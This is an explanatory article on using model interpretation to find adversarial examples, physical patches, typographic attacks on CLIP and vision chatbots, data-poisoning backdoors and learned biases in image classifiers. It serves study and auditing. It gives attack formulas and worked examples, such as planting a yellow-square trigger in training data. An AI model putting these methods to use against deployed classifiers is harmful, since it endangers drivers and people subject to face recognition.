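# Using model interpretation to find adversarial weaknesses and learned bias in image classifiers

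## What image classifiers are and why accuracy does not show their faults

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "cat", "ambulance" or "pneumonia". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled example images because nobody knows how to write the rules by hand. Developers judge a classifier mainly by its accuracy, the share of images in a held-back test set that it labels correctly, but a classifier with high accuracy can still have serious faults. Someone can create an adversarial example by deliberately changing an image, often too slightly for people to see, so that the classifier mislabels it. A classifier can also rely on a spurious cue, something that went with the right label in the training images but has no real connection to it, like the grass under a cow. It has a social bias if its output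 depends on a person's apparent race or gender and the task does not justify that. Interpretation tools, which show people what a trained model responds to or how it reaches its output, are one proposed way to find all of these faults.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A photograph of 800 by 600 pixels therefore has 1.44 million numbers, and moving the camera slightly changes all of them. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, shows how a simple rule called a linear classifier turns these numbers into a score for each class. It multiplies every number in the image by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Each class has its own weights and constant.

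A worked example uses an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat constant is 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The dog weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the dog constant is 3.2, which gives a dog score of 437.9. If the image shows a cat, these weights are bad and training has to change them.

Training needs a measure of how bad the scores are, called the loss. A function called softmax first turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In a second example from the lecture, scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the right class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 2.04, and it would be zero if the classifier had given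 "cat" a probability of 1. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the training images many times.

A neural network stacks many such linear steps. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, such as one that gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Without the non-linear functions, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Neural Networks*, a draft chapter of Torralba, Isola and Freeman's 2024 textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision*, distinguishes a network's parameters from its activations. The parameters are the weights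 and constants, which training fixes once for the whole dataset. The activations are the values that the neurons take for one image, and the class scores are the activations of the last layer. A "feature" is a pattern that a network represents in these activations, such as an edge, a texture or an object part.

The same calculus can also measure how fast a class score changes as each *pixel* changes, with the weights held fixed. For a linear classifier, these rates are the weights themselves. In the four-pixel example, raising the third pixel by 1 raises the dog score by 2.1, and changing the fourth pixel has no effect on it. In a deep network, the score depends on the pixels nonlinearly, so the rates differ from image to image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore approximates the score S near a given image I₀ with a linear formula, S(I)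 ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀. One backward pass through the network computes w. Its largest entries in magnitude mark the pixels where a small change moves the score most.

That description fits two different tasks. A person who wants to understand an output can colour each pixel by the size of its entry in w to make a heatmap of what mattered. An attacker can use the same w to change each pixel slightly in whichever direction lowers the correct class's score. Torralba and colleagues group attacks with network visualisation because both keep the parameters fixed and search for an input that achieves some objective.

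Classifiers differ in how they connect their layers. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it detects an edge or a patch of fur in the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and passes information between any two of them through parallel units called attention heads. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, can use either design for its image part but is trained differently. Training on captioned images moves the list of numbers that represents each image closer to the list that represents its caption. To classify an image, the user writes the candidate labels as text and picks the label whose list is closest to the image's.

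Much of the research on these models uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs and the yearly contest built on it. The contest began in 2010, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The 2013 version, on which Simonyan and colleagues trained their network, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures from image search engines and then paid online workers to confirm that each one contained the object, according to *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017). Each picture has one label, although many show several things. For example, a photograph labelled "airliner" also shows a wing, but a classifier that answers "wing" is marked wrong.

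An accuracy figure can make a classifier look worse than it is. Stock and Cisse took every validation image that ResNet-101, a well-known convolutional network, had got wrong, and asked five workers whether the network's label was relevant to the picture. When a label counted as correct if at least four of the five accepted it, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%, so people found more than half of the network's official mistakes reasonable. An accuracy figure can also make a classifier look better than it is, which is more dangerous.

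### What a test set leaves out

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling their images and setting some aside. This catches a model that has only memorised its training images, because memorised answers don't help with new images. But the training and test sets still come from the same source, so they share the same accidental patterns.

Suppose a wildlife group wants to tell foxes from badgers and has 1,000 night photographs, 500 of each animal. One of its two cameras prints a white date stamp in the corner of every picture. That camera took 475 of the fox pictures and 25 of the badger pictures, and the other camera took the rest. The group trains a classifier on 800 pictures picked at random and tests it on the remaining 200. A classifier that labels stamped pictures "fox" and unstamped pictures "badger" will get about 190 of the 200 right. One that uses the animal's shape and mislabels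 the occasional blurred picture might also get 190 right, so both would score 95%. The group then takes the camera without the stamp to another forest and photographs 100 foxes and 100 badgers. The classifier that uses shape still gets about 190 right, but the one that uses the stamp labels every picture "badger" and gets 100 right, about the same as random guessing.

About ten of the 200 test pictures showed a badger with a stamp or a fox without one, and the stamp rule failed on all of them. Anyone who suspected the stamp could have found the problem by sorting the test pictures by camera. But a score of 95% gives no reason to suspect it, and if the first camera had taken all of the foxes and none of the badgers, there would have been no exceptions to find. Even a million more photographs from the same two cameras would not have helped, because they would carry the same cue.

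*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real example of this, in which a small network learned to classify drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the original drawings equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favours shape, the rule people have in mind. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token visible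 on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well by combining that with how common the disease was there.

Test sets contain spurious cues but usually no adversarial examples, partly because each image has so many possible variants. An image in CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset, has 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, there are more than 10^1,465 versions of the image (slightly fewer if some numbers are already 0 or 255). A person could not tell these versions apart, and the test set contains only one of them. Checking a few thousand more at random would probably not reveal an adversarial example either. An attacker instead follows the pixel gradient, which points towards the versions that do the most damage to the model's prediction. Accuracy estimates a model's average performance on the kind of images that were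 collected, while an attack, as Geirhos and colleagues describe it, tests the model's worst case.

### The case for interpretation

From here the usual argument for interpretation tools takes four premises:

1. Trained classifiers have these faults.
2. Accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data hides them.
3. A person who sees what the model uses will notice them.
4. A person who has noticed a fault can repair it.

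If all four hold, anyone who trains or deploys a classifier has good reason to look inside it first.

In early work, Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know which aspects of visual appearance a network had captured, and they did not mention attacks or bias. Three years later, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) made nearly all of this argument and introduced a tool named LIME. LIME hides random parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that shows which parts mattered. The paper's most telling example is a text classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one prediction, LIME showed that the classifier had given weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99%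 of those belonged to "Atheism".

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted a way to check that models "reflect our values". They applied their tool to race and gender in two widely used image networks and added an appendix on adversarial examples. Stock and Cisse cited both attacks and bias as their reasons for studying explanations. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) start from the weakness of test sets, which they say can reinforce a dataset's biases and miss failures on unfamiliar inputs.

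Recorded attacks and biases show that a great many classifiers have such faults, though how common and how harmful the faults are has to be measured case by case. The reasoning about foxes and badgers is almost enough to show that accuracy hides them, but it applies only to test sets from the same source as the training data. A better test could expose the faults, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing on images that deliberately differ from the training data, with new backgrounds, viewpoints or textures. But somebody has to think of the variation first, so interpretation is useful if it helps people work out which variation to try.

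The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that seeing what the model uses will expose the fault. For that to happen, the tool has to represent the model accurately, and the person has to interpret the result correctly and recognise what it shows as a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues had an easy case, since anyone can tell that "Posting" is no evidence of atheism. Images are harder to interpret. A heatmap that highlights a doctor's face does not show whether the network responded to the stethoscope beside it, the expression or the gender. Geirhos and colleagues note that some of the patterns networks rely on are almost invisible to the human eye, so a tool could display one faithfully and the viewer still might not understand it. The claim could well be true for many biases but not for many attacks. The tools also have to improve on the easier method of going through the model's errors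 by hand, and Casper and colleagues count comparatively few cases where the tools have found a previously unknown fault.

A repair needs its own evidence that it worked. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation makes the remedy clear, for instance removing leaked information from the training data. But in their own example, after the message headers were removed, the classifier picked up the names of people who posted often, which would be just as useless on posts from anywhere else.

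The tools themselves fall into six broad families:

- Heatmaps mark how much each part of an image contributed to the output.
- Concept tests measure how strongly an output depends on an idea that the tester defines with example images, such as stripes for the class "zebra".
- Example selection picks out real images that typify what a model has learned about a class, along with some that fit it badly.
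- Feature inspection looks for the patterns that neurons, or combinations of neurons, respond to.
- Image synthesis builds a new image that drives a chosen score or neuron as high as possible.
- Automated agents are AI systems that run experiments on a network, propose an explanation of its behaviour and test it.

Some interpretation methods share the limits of a test set. A heatmap needs an image to explain, and example selection can only pick from existing images. If every photograph had come from the camera that adds a stamp, no heatmap of those photographs could show how the classifier treats a fox without a stamp. Casper and colleagues favour image synthesis because it can produce a trigger for a failure that no existing dataset contains.

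## The attacks to look for

Most attacks on an image classifier change the picture given to a trained model, either by editing the digital file or by altering something in front of the camera. A backdoor attack happens earlier, usually when someone tampers with the training images. Some attacks are invisible, others look like graffiti or an odd sticker, and one is a readable word on a note, so interpretation tools have to be used differently for each.

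### The perturbation budget

When the attacker edits the digital file, an adversarial example has an exact definition. Take an image x with correct label y, a classifier g and the loss ℓ, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. In the definition that Stock and Cisse use, the adversarial example x̃ is the image with the highest loss among all those close enough to x:

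x̃ = argmax ℓ(g(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. In practice, attackers rarely need the exact maximum and accept any image within the budget that the classifier mislabels.

The norm ‖x′ − x‖ₚ measures the size of the whole change as one number. The ∞-norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The 0-norm (not strictly a norm) is the number of values that changed. If one value rises by 3, another falls by 4 and the rest stay the same, the ∞-norm is 4, the 2-norm is 5 and the 0-norm is 2.

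The budget is an imperfect proxy for what people cannot see. Adding 1 to every number in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels makes no visible difference, but the change has a 2-norm of about 388. Raising a single number from 0 to 255 has a 2-norm of only 255, yet a careful viewer might spot the dot. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) cites an attack that fooled a classifier on most of the tiny images in CIFAR-10 by changing one pixel in each.

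### How an attacker computes the change

Finding the true maximum is too hard for a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a cheap approximation called the fast gradient sign method. It treats the loss as linear near x. Against a linear function with an ∞-norm budget, the best move is to change every number by the full ε, upwards where that raises the loss and downwards where it lowers it:

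x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(g(x), y))

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient, so an attack takes about as long as a single training step. The attacker then clips any pixel values outside the range 0 to 255.

The four-pixel classifier from the lecture on linear classifiers shows the arithmetic. Suppose its picture shows a dog, so the higher score is the correct one, at 437.9 for dog against −96.8 for cat. The dog weights are higher than the cat weights on the first three pixels and lower on the fourth, so with ε = 10 the attacker subtracts 10 from each of the first three and adds 10 to the fourth. The dog score drops to 388.9 and the cat score rises to −74.8. The gap narrows by 71 points, far too little to change the label. But an ordinary classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers, and the effects of small changes to all of them can add up to enough to change it.

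In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step can overshoot. The repeated version takes several smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time and trims the total change to at most ε. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), this works better than the single step. When Stock and Cisse attacked ResNet-101 with at most ten steps of size 0.001, its accuracy on ImageNet validation images fell from 77.31% to 7.96%.

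These attacks are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and changes the image in the direction that *lowers* the loss for that label. This usually takes a larger change, especially if the chosen label is unrelated to anything in the picture.

### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r, measured in the 2-norm, that makes the network give the image that label. They minimised the loss for the wrong label plus a constant c times the size of r, and tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still worked.

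"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports that a barely visible change could make a network misclassify any image tested. The tests covered networks for handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and YouTube images. AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while the network still got 51% right under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to people.

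Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that the attacker doesn't need a careful search. In their best-known example, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a single gradient-sign step of ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store. With ε = 0.25, a simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of a test set of handwritten digits. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4% and had an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, the error rate was 87.15%.

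In the digit figures, a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range from black to white. People can see it but can still read the digits easily. All of these figures also describe networks from 2013 to 2018 that had no special training against attacks. They show that the weakness exists, but they don't measure how vulnerable the models of 2026 are.

A person who compares the panda with its altered copy sees no difference. The alteration is a faint pattern across the entire image, so there is no single object to highlight. An interpretation tool would have to show that the "gibbon" score responds to this pattern, and ideally which features inside the network the pattern activates. A heatmap is poorly suited to this because it ranks regions, and here nearly every region contributes a little.

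### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, and an attack that uses them is called *white-box*. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs, so they have to estimate the gradient from many queries, or attack a substitute model and hope the result also works on the target.

An altered image that fools one network often fools others too, especially if the change is larger. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They then altered images just enough that one network misclassified all of them. A differently built network trained on the same half misclassified 26.2% of the altered images. A network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9%, compared with about 2% of unaltered images. When the researchers made the same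 changes about 40% larger on average, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that strength produced error rates under 3%.

*FACESEC*, a framework for testing face recognition systems, found that knowing a network's architecture helped a black-box attacker considerably more than knowing its training data. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives a developer limited protection if the model uses a standard, published design. An auditor normally has the weights and should use them, because a white-box search is the closest available approximation of the worst-case attack.

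### Prints, objects and patches

An attacker who cannot edit the image file needs a change that still works after a camera photographs it. In the experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), an ImageNet classifier mislabelled a large fraction of adversarial images photographed with a phone, even though the attack made no adjustment for the camera. A later experiment of the same design, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), had the opposite result. With perturbation budgets between 2 and 16 out of 255, distortions from the printer destroyed the perturbations, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. Attacks that took the printer and camera into account did work, and often reduced accuracy to zero. Whether an unadapted attack survives apparently depends a good deal on the equipment and the method, and an attacker who prepares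 for printing is much more likely to succeed.

Moving the camera causes further trouble for the attacker, since a change that works head-on may fail from the side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising over many views at once. If t stands for a random view of the object, with its own angle, distance and lighting, their method looks for the surface texture x′ that maximises the average, over all t, of

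log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x))

The first term rewards the wrong label. The second penalises visible change, and the constant λ sets the weight of that penalty. The team 3D-printed a turtle with such a texture and photographed it from 100 varied viewpoints. InceptionV3, a standard ImageNet network, labelled it "rifle" in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs. Two objects are a small sample, but in simulation the attack succeeded on an average of 83.4% of views across 200 combinations of object and target label.

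A person still sees a turtle with slightly strange colouring. An interpretation tool would have to show that the network treats parts of the shell's texture as evidence for "rifle" from almost any angle. Someone inspecting only the turtle class could easily miss this, because it concerns how the network recognises rifles.

An adversarial patch is visible in the image. Brown and colleagues trained a round sticker by pasting it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, each time adjusting its colours to raise the classifier's probability for "toaster". Because the training averages over photographs, the attacker doesn't need to know the scene. VGG16, another ImageNet network, labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was beside the banana, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

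Brown and colleagues also trained a patch on four ImageNet networks and tested it on a fifth, using 400 images for each patch size. The patch was far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in the same way. The printed patch also worked against a phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The sticker is obvious, but Brown and colleagues point out that people may take it for art, and they made a version that resembles a tie-dyed peace sign. Newer patches blend in better. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes some made with image-generating networks to look ordinary while fooling systems that locate objects.

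A patch is probably the easiest attack for an interpretation tool to detect once it has been used, because a heatmap only has to mark the sticker. Before an attack there is no sticker to mark, so the tool must work out from the network alone what kind of pattern would push it towards "toaster" more strongly than a real toaster does.

### Road signs and glasses

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied similar methods to stop signs. They confined the change to areas shaped like graffiti, used only colours a printer can reproduce, and optimised over simulated changes and photographs of signs at different distances and angles. They used a small amount of model interpretation to decide where the stickers should go, running the attack once over the whole sign with a penalty that concentrates the change in a few places,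 then choosing those places for the stickers.

Black and white stickers on a real stop sign caused a road-sign classifier to label it "speed limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video taken in a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour. Stickers designed to read "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded in 66.67% of the stationary tests.

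Those well-known numbers are limited evidence about real cars. The researchers built both classifiers themselves, and one distinguished only 17 kinds of sign, with 91% accuracy. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the attack produced the intended wrong label in an average of 70% of pictures on one classifier and 60% on the other, and it produced some wrong label in 90% and 100%, respectively. A car also has to find the sign in the scene, and the researchers left attacks on the detectors that do this to separate work.

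A driver would still stop at a vandalised stop sign, but for a network, a few rectangles can outweigh the red octagon and the word "STOP". A tool should expose this fault. Showing which areas of the sign the network relies on would be a good start, and Eykholt and colleagues' search for weak spots suggests that this is feasible.

Attackers try to make a face-recognition system identify them as someone else, or at least fail to recognise them. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed coloured patterns on eyeglass frames that covered only about 6.5% of the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). Three of the researchers tested the frames against networks trained to recognise either 10 or 143 people, including themselves. All three avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation varied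 widely. One man was identified as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, while another was identified as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. The team also succeeded at impersonation against a commercial system whose internals they did not know.

In an attack that uses colourful glasses, onlookers just see a person wearing glasses. A heatmap might well highlight the frames, but an auditor could dismiss this because the frames sit around the eyes, which a face recogniser ought to use. It would be more useful to show that changing the colour of the frames can change the predicted identity while the face stays the same. This requires swapping the glasses and checking the output.

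### Words as attacks

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts a misleading written word in the picture. OpenAI described the attack on its own CLIP model in 2021, alongside the paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, after finding neurons that respond both to an object and to its written name. A word handwritten on paper was often enough to fool the model. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a model as vulnerable if, over many images with a misleading word added, it is much more likely to output the word than the object. The paper's example is a cat with the word "Goose" on it. The weakness extends to chatbots that accept images, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, because they have used CLIP's image encoder to process them.

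*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real photographs. Nine people photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The 1,162 pictures cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words. For comparison, the researchers made two more versions of each picture, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the word then typed back in by computer. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

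Across 99 CLIP-like models, the handwritten notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed words by 36. The table gives results for some of these models and for several chatbots.

| Model | Accuracy with blank note | Accuracy with misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
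| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing between the two options would score 50%. OpenAI's CLIP model scored well below that because it picked the word in about two thirds of the pictures. Size does not explain the differences among the CLIP-like models, but training data matters a lot. One design, trained separately on ten datasets, scored from 68.4% to 91.8% on the attacked pictures. Both LLaVA models in the table use the vulnerable CLIP model from the first row, but the 34B version did much better, which suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for a weak image model. Llama 3.2 Vision shows that a large model does not necessarily resist the attack.

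The best models at the time had mostly overcome this simple form of the attack. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) lost about 3 points of accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lost about 8. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may lose less. But the test used one plain note per picture. A determined attacker would try different wordings, sizes and positions, and the models' accuracy did fall as the notes got larger.

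Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested how such a mistake affects a robot that has to find an object in a simulated home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker with the object's name closer to the robot's starting point than the object itself. In 40 of 59 trials (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker but in three cases a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker. The robot stored each label in a map of the house and never checked it again, so an early misreading could determine what it picked up much later.

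The rate applies to a narrow setting. The unmodified robot uses a detector that ignores text, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to imitate other robot designs. The robot also performed poorly without any sticker. In 1,199 such trials, it completed 10 and failed only at the final step in another 49, and the test used only those 59. The study is better evidence for how an error spreads through a system than for how often a sticker would fool household robots.

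People see the note, read it and are not confused. The network may be reading the word or reacting to the coloured paper, and a tool has to tell which, but a heatmap would highlight the note in either case. In the SCAM pictures where the note is blanked out, the paper is still there and accuracy is about 99%, which shows that the word causes the errors in that test. Without pairs of pictures that differ only in the word, the tool would have to show that the network represents the word's *meaning* and that this representation affects the label.

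### Backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen label whenever a particular trigger appears in the picture. On all other pictures, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 50,000 images, and an attacker slips in 500 pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "speed limit". Training adjusts the model to fit these images along with the rest, and the easiest way to fit them all is to keep using the sign's shape in general but answer "speed limit" whenever the square is there. Anyone can later trigger the rule by putting a matching yellow sticker on a real stop sign.

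This is like the date stamp on the fox photographs, except that somebody put the cue there on purpose. The attacker may not even need false labels, which a person checking the data could catch. Putting the square only on genuine speed-limit signs also ties it to that label, though more weakly, because the network can still classify those pictures correctly from the sign alone. Attackers can also use routes other than the training data. Iranmanesh and Liu mention attacks that hide backdoors in ready-made robot components and in small add-on files of weights that people share to adapt a model.

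A patch exploits whatever the network has learned, so an attacker has to search for a pattern that works. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern, called the trigger, beforehand. It can be as ordinary as a pair of sunglasses, so even someone who sees it in use has little reason to find it odd. Clean test images do not contain the trigger, so the model's accuracy and heatmaps on them look normal. An auditor's tool therefore has to reconstruct the trigger from the model without an example, and researchers now plant backdoors deliberately to measure which tools can do this.

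## The learned biases to look for

A classifier can also go wrong when nobody attacks it, because it has learned something unwanted from ordinary training images. People call this "bias", but the word covers three different faults:

- Reliance on a spurious cue means that the output depends on something with no real connection to the right label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention classifiers that recognised wolves by the snow behind them and horses by a copyright tag.
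- Unequal error rates mean that the classifier makes more mistakes on one group of people or images than on another.
- A harmful association is a link between a group of people and a stereotype or an insult.

A classifier can be equally accurate for women and men and still base its answers on gender. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) gives an example with 80 photographs, in which the task is to say whether a person is painting. Thirty of the 40 women are painting, and 10 of the 40 men are. Suppose a classifier ignores the brush and canvas and answers "painting" for every woman and "not painting" for every man. It is right about 30 women and 30 men, so its accuracy is 75% for both. An auditor who compares accuracy by gender will find no gap, even though the output depends only on gender.

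Splitting the errors by type reveals that the classifier mislabels all ten women who are not painting and all ten men who are painting. Whether it has also learned a harmful association depends on the label. "Painting" is not an insulting label, but the same errors with "nurse" would repeat a stereotype. Conversely, a classifier could use only the right evidence and still make more mistakes on dark-skinned people, for instance because the camera underexposed their faces.

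### Animals and their backgrounds

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a real version of the fox and badger problem. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten camera traps, fixed cameras that passing animals set off. The network mislabelled 19.06% of pictures taken at the same places on other days, and 41.04% of pictures from nine new places in the same region with a similar mix of species. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first, so the scenery can't be the whole explanation. Differences in lighting and camera type probably contributed.

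In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect". Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from another picture of the right class. Both sets of pictures had been cut and pasted, so clumsy editing does not explain the gap. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class.

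Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested the same idea on 35 models, including CLIP and other vision transformers. They pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy fell steadily as the backgrounds became less related, by about 9 to 19 points in total. Six representative models also predicted the missing object in 13.3% of pictures that showed only the background, even though there were 1,000 possible labels. The result depends somewhat on how relatedness is measured. Bersch and colleagues used the weights of trained classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve.

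The background can be useful evidence. People use context too, and a blurred shape on a lake is probably a boat. Relying on the background becomes a fault when the classifier has to work where the usual link between object and background does not hold, or when the background outweighs a plainly visible object.

### Texture and shape

Networks trained on ImageNet can rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to what many researchers used to assume. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks chose from 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time.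 The researchers then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network chose the shape 81% of the time, which suggests that the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

Later work has found problems with this test. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background, and the shape scores of ordinary networks rose about as much as retraining on stylised images had raised them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the images were hard to recognise. With the full list of ImageNet labels to choose from, convolutional networks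 named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The score also doesn't show how well a network recognises either one. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from pictures. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture, but only 28% after the researchers cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes such as ears and wheels. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape. But their own checks showed that the two treatments were not equally strong,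 since smoothing left about half of the measured texture and shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape.

The evidence best supports the claim that older networks relied on small local details much more than people do, and that better training reduces this reliance. This is narrower than the 2018 claim. Texture still matters, however. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still favoured texture when it conflicted with shape, and that networks trained with help from text moved towards shape.

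### Hospital marks in X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the original study of the network that learned to identify hospitals. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

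The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the combined set, so much of the network's 0.931 came from identifying the patient's hospital.

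Zech and colleagues also tested the cause directly by building training sets with the same size and overall rate of pneumonia, changing only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
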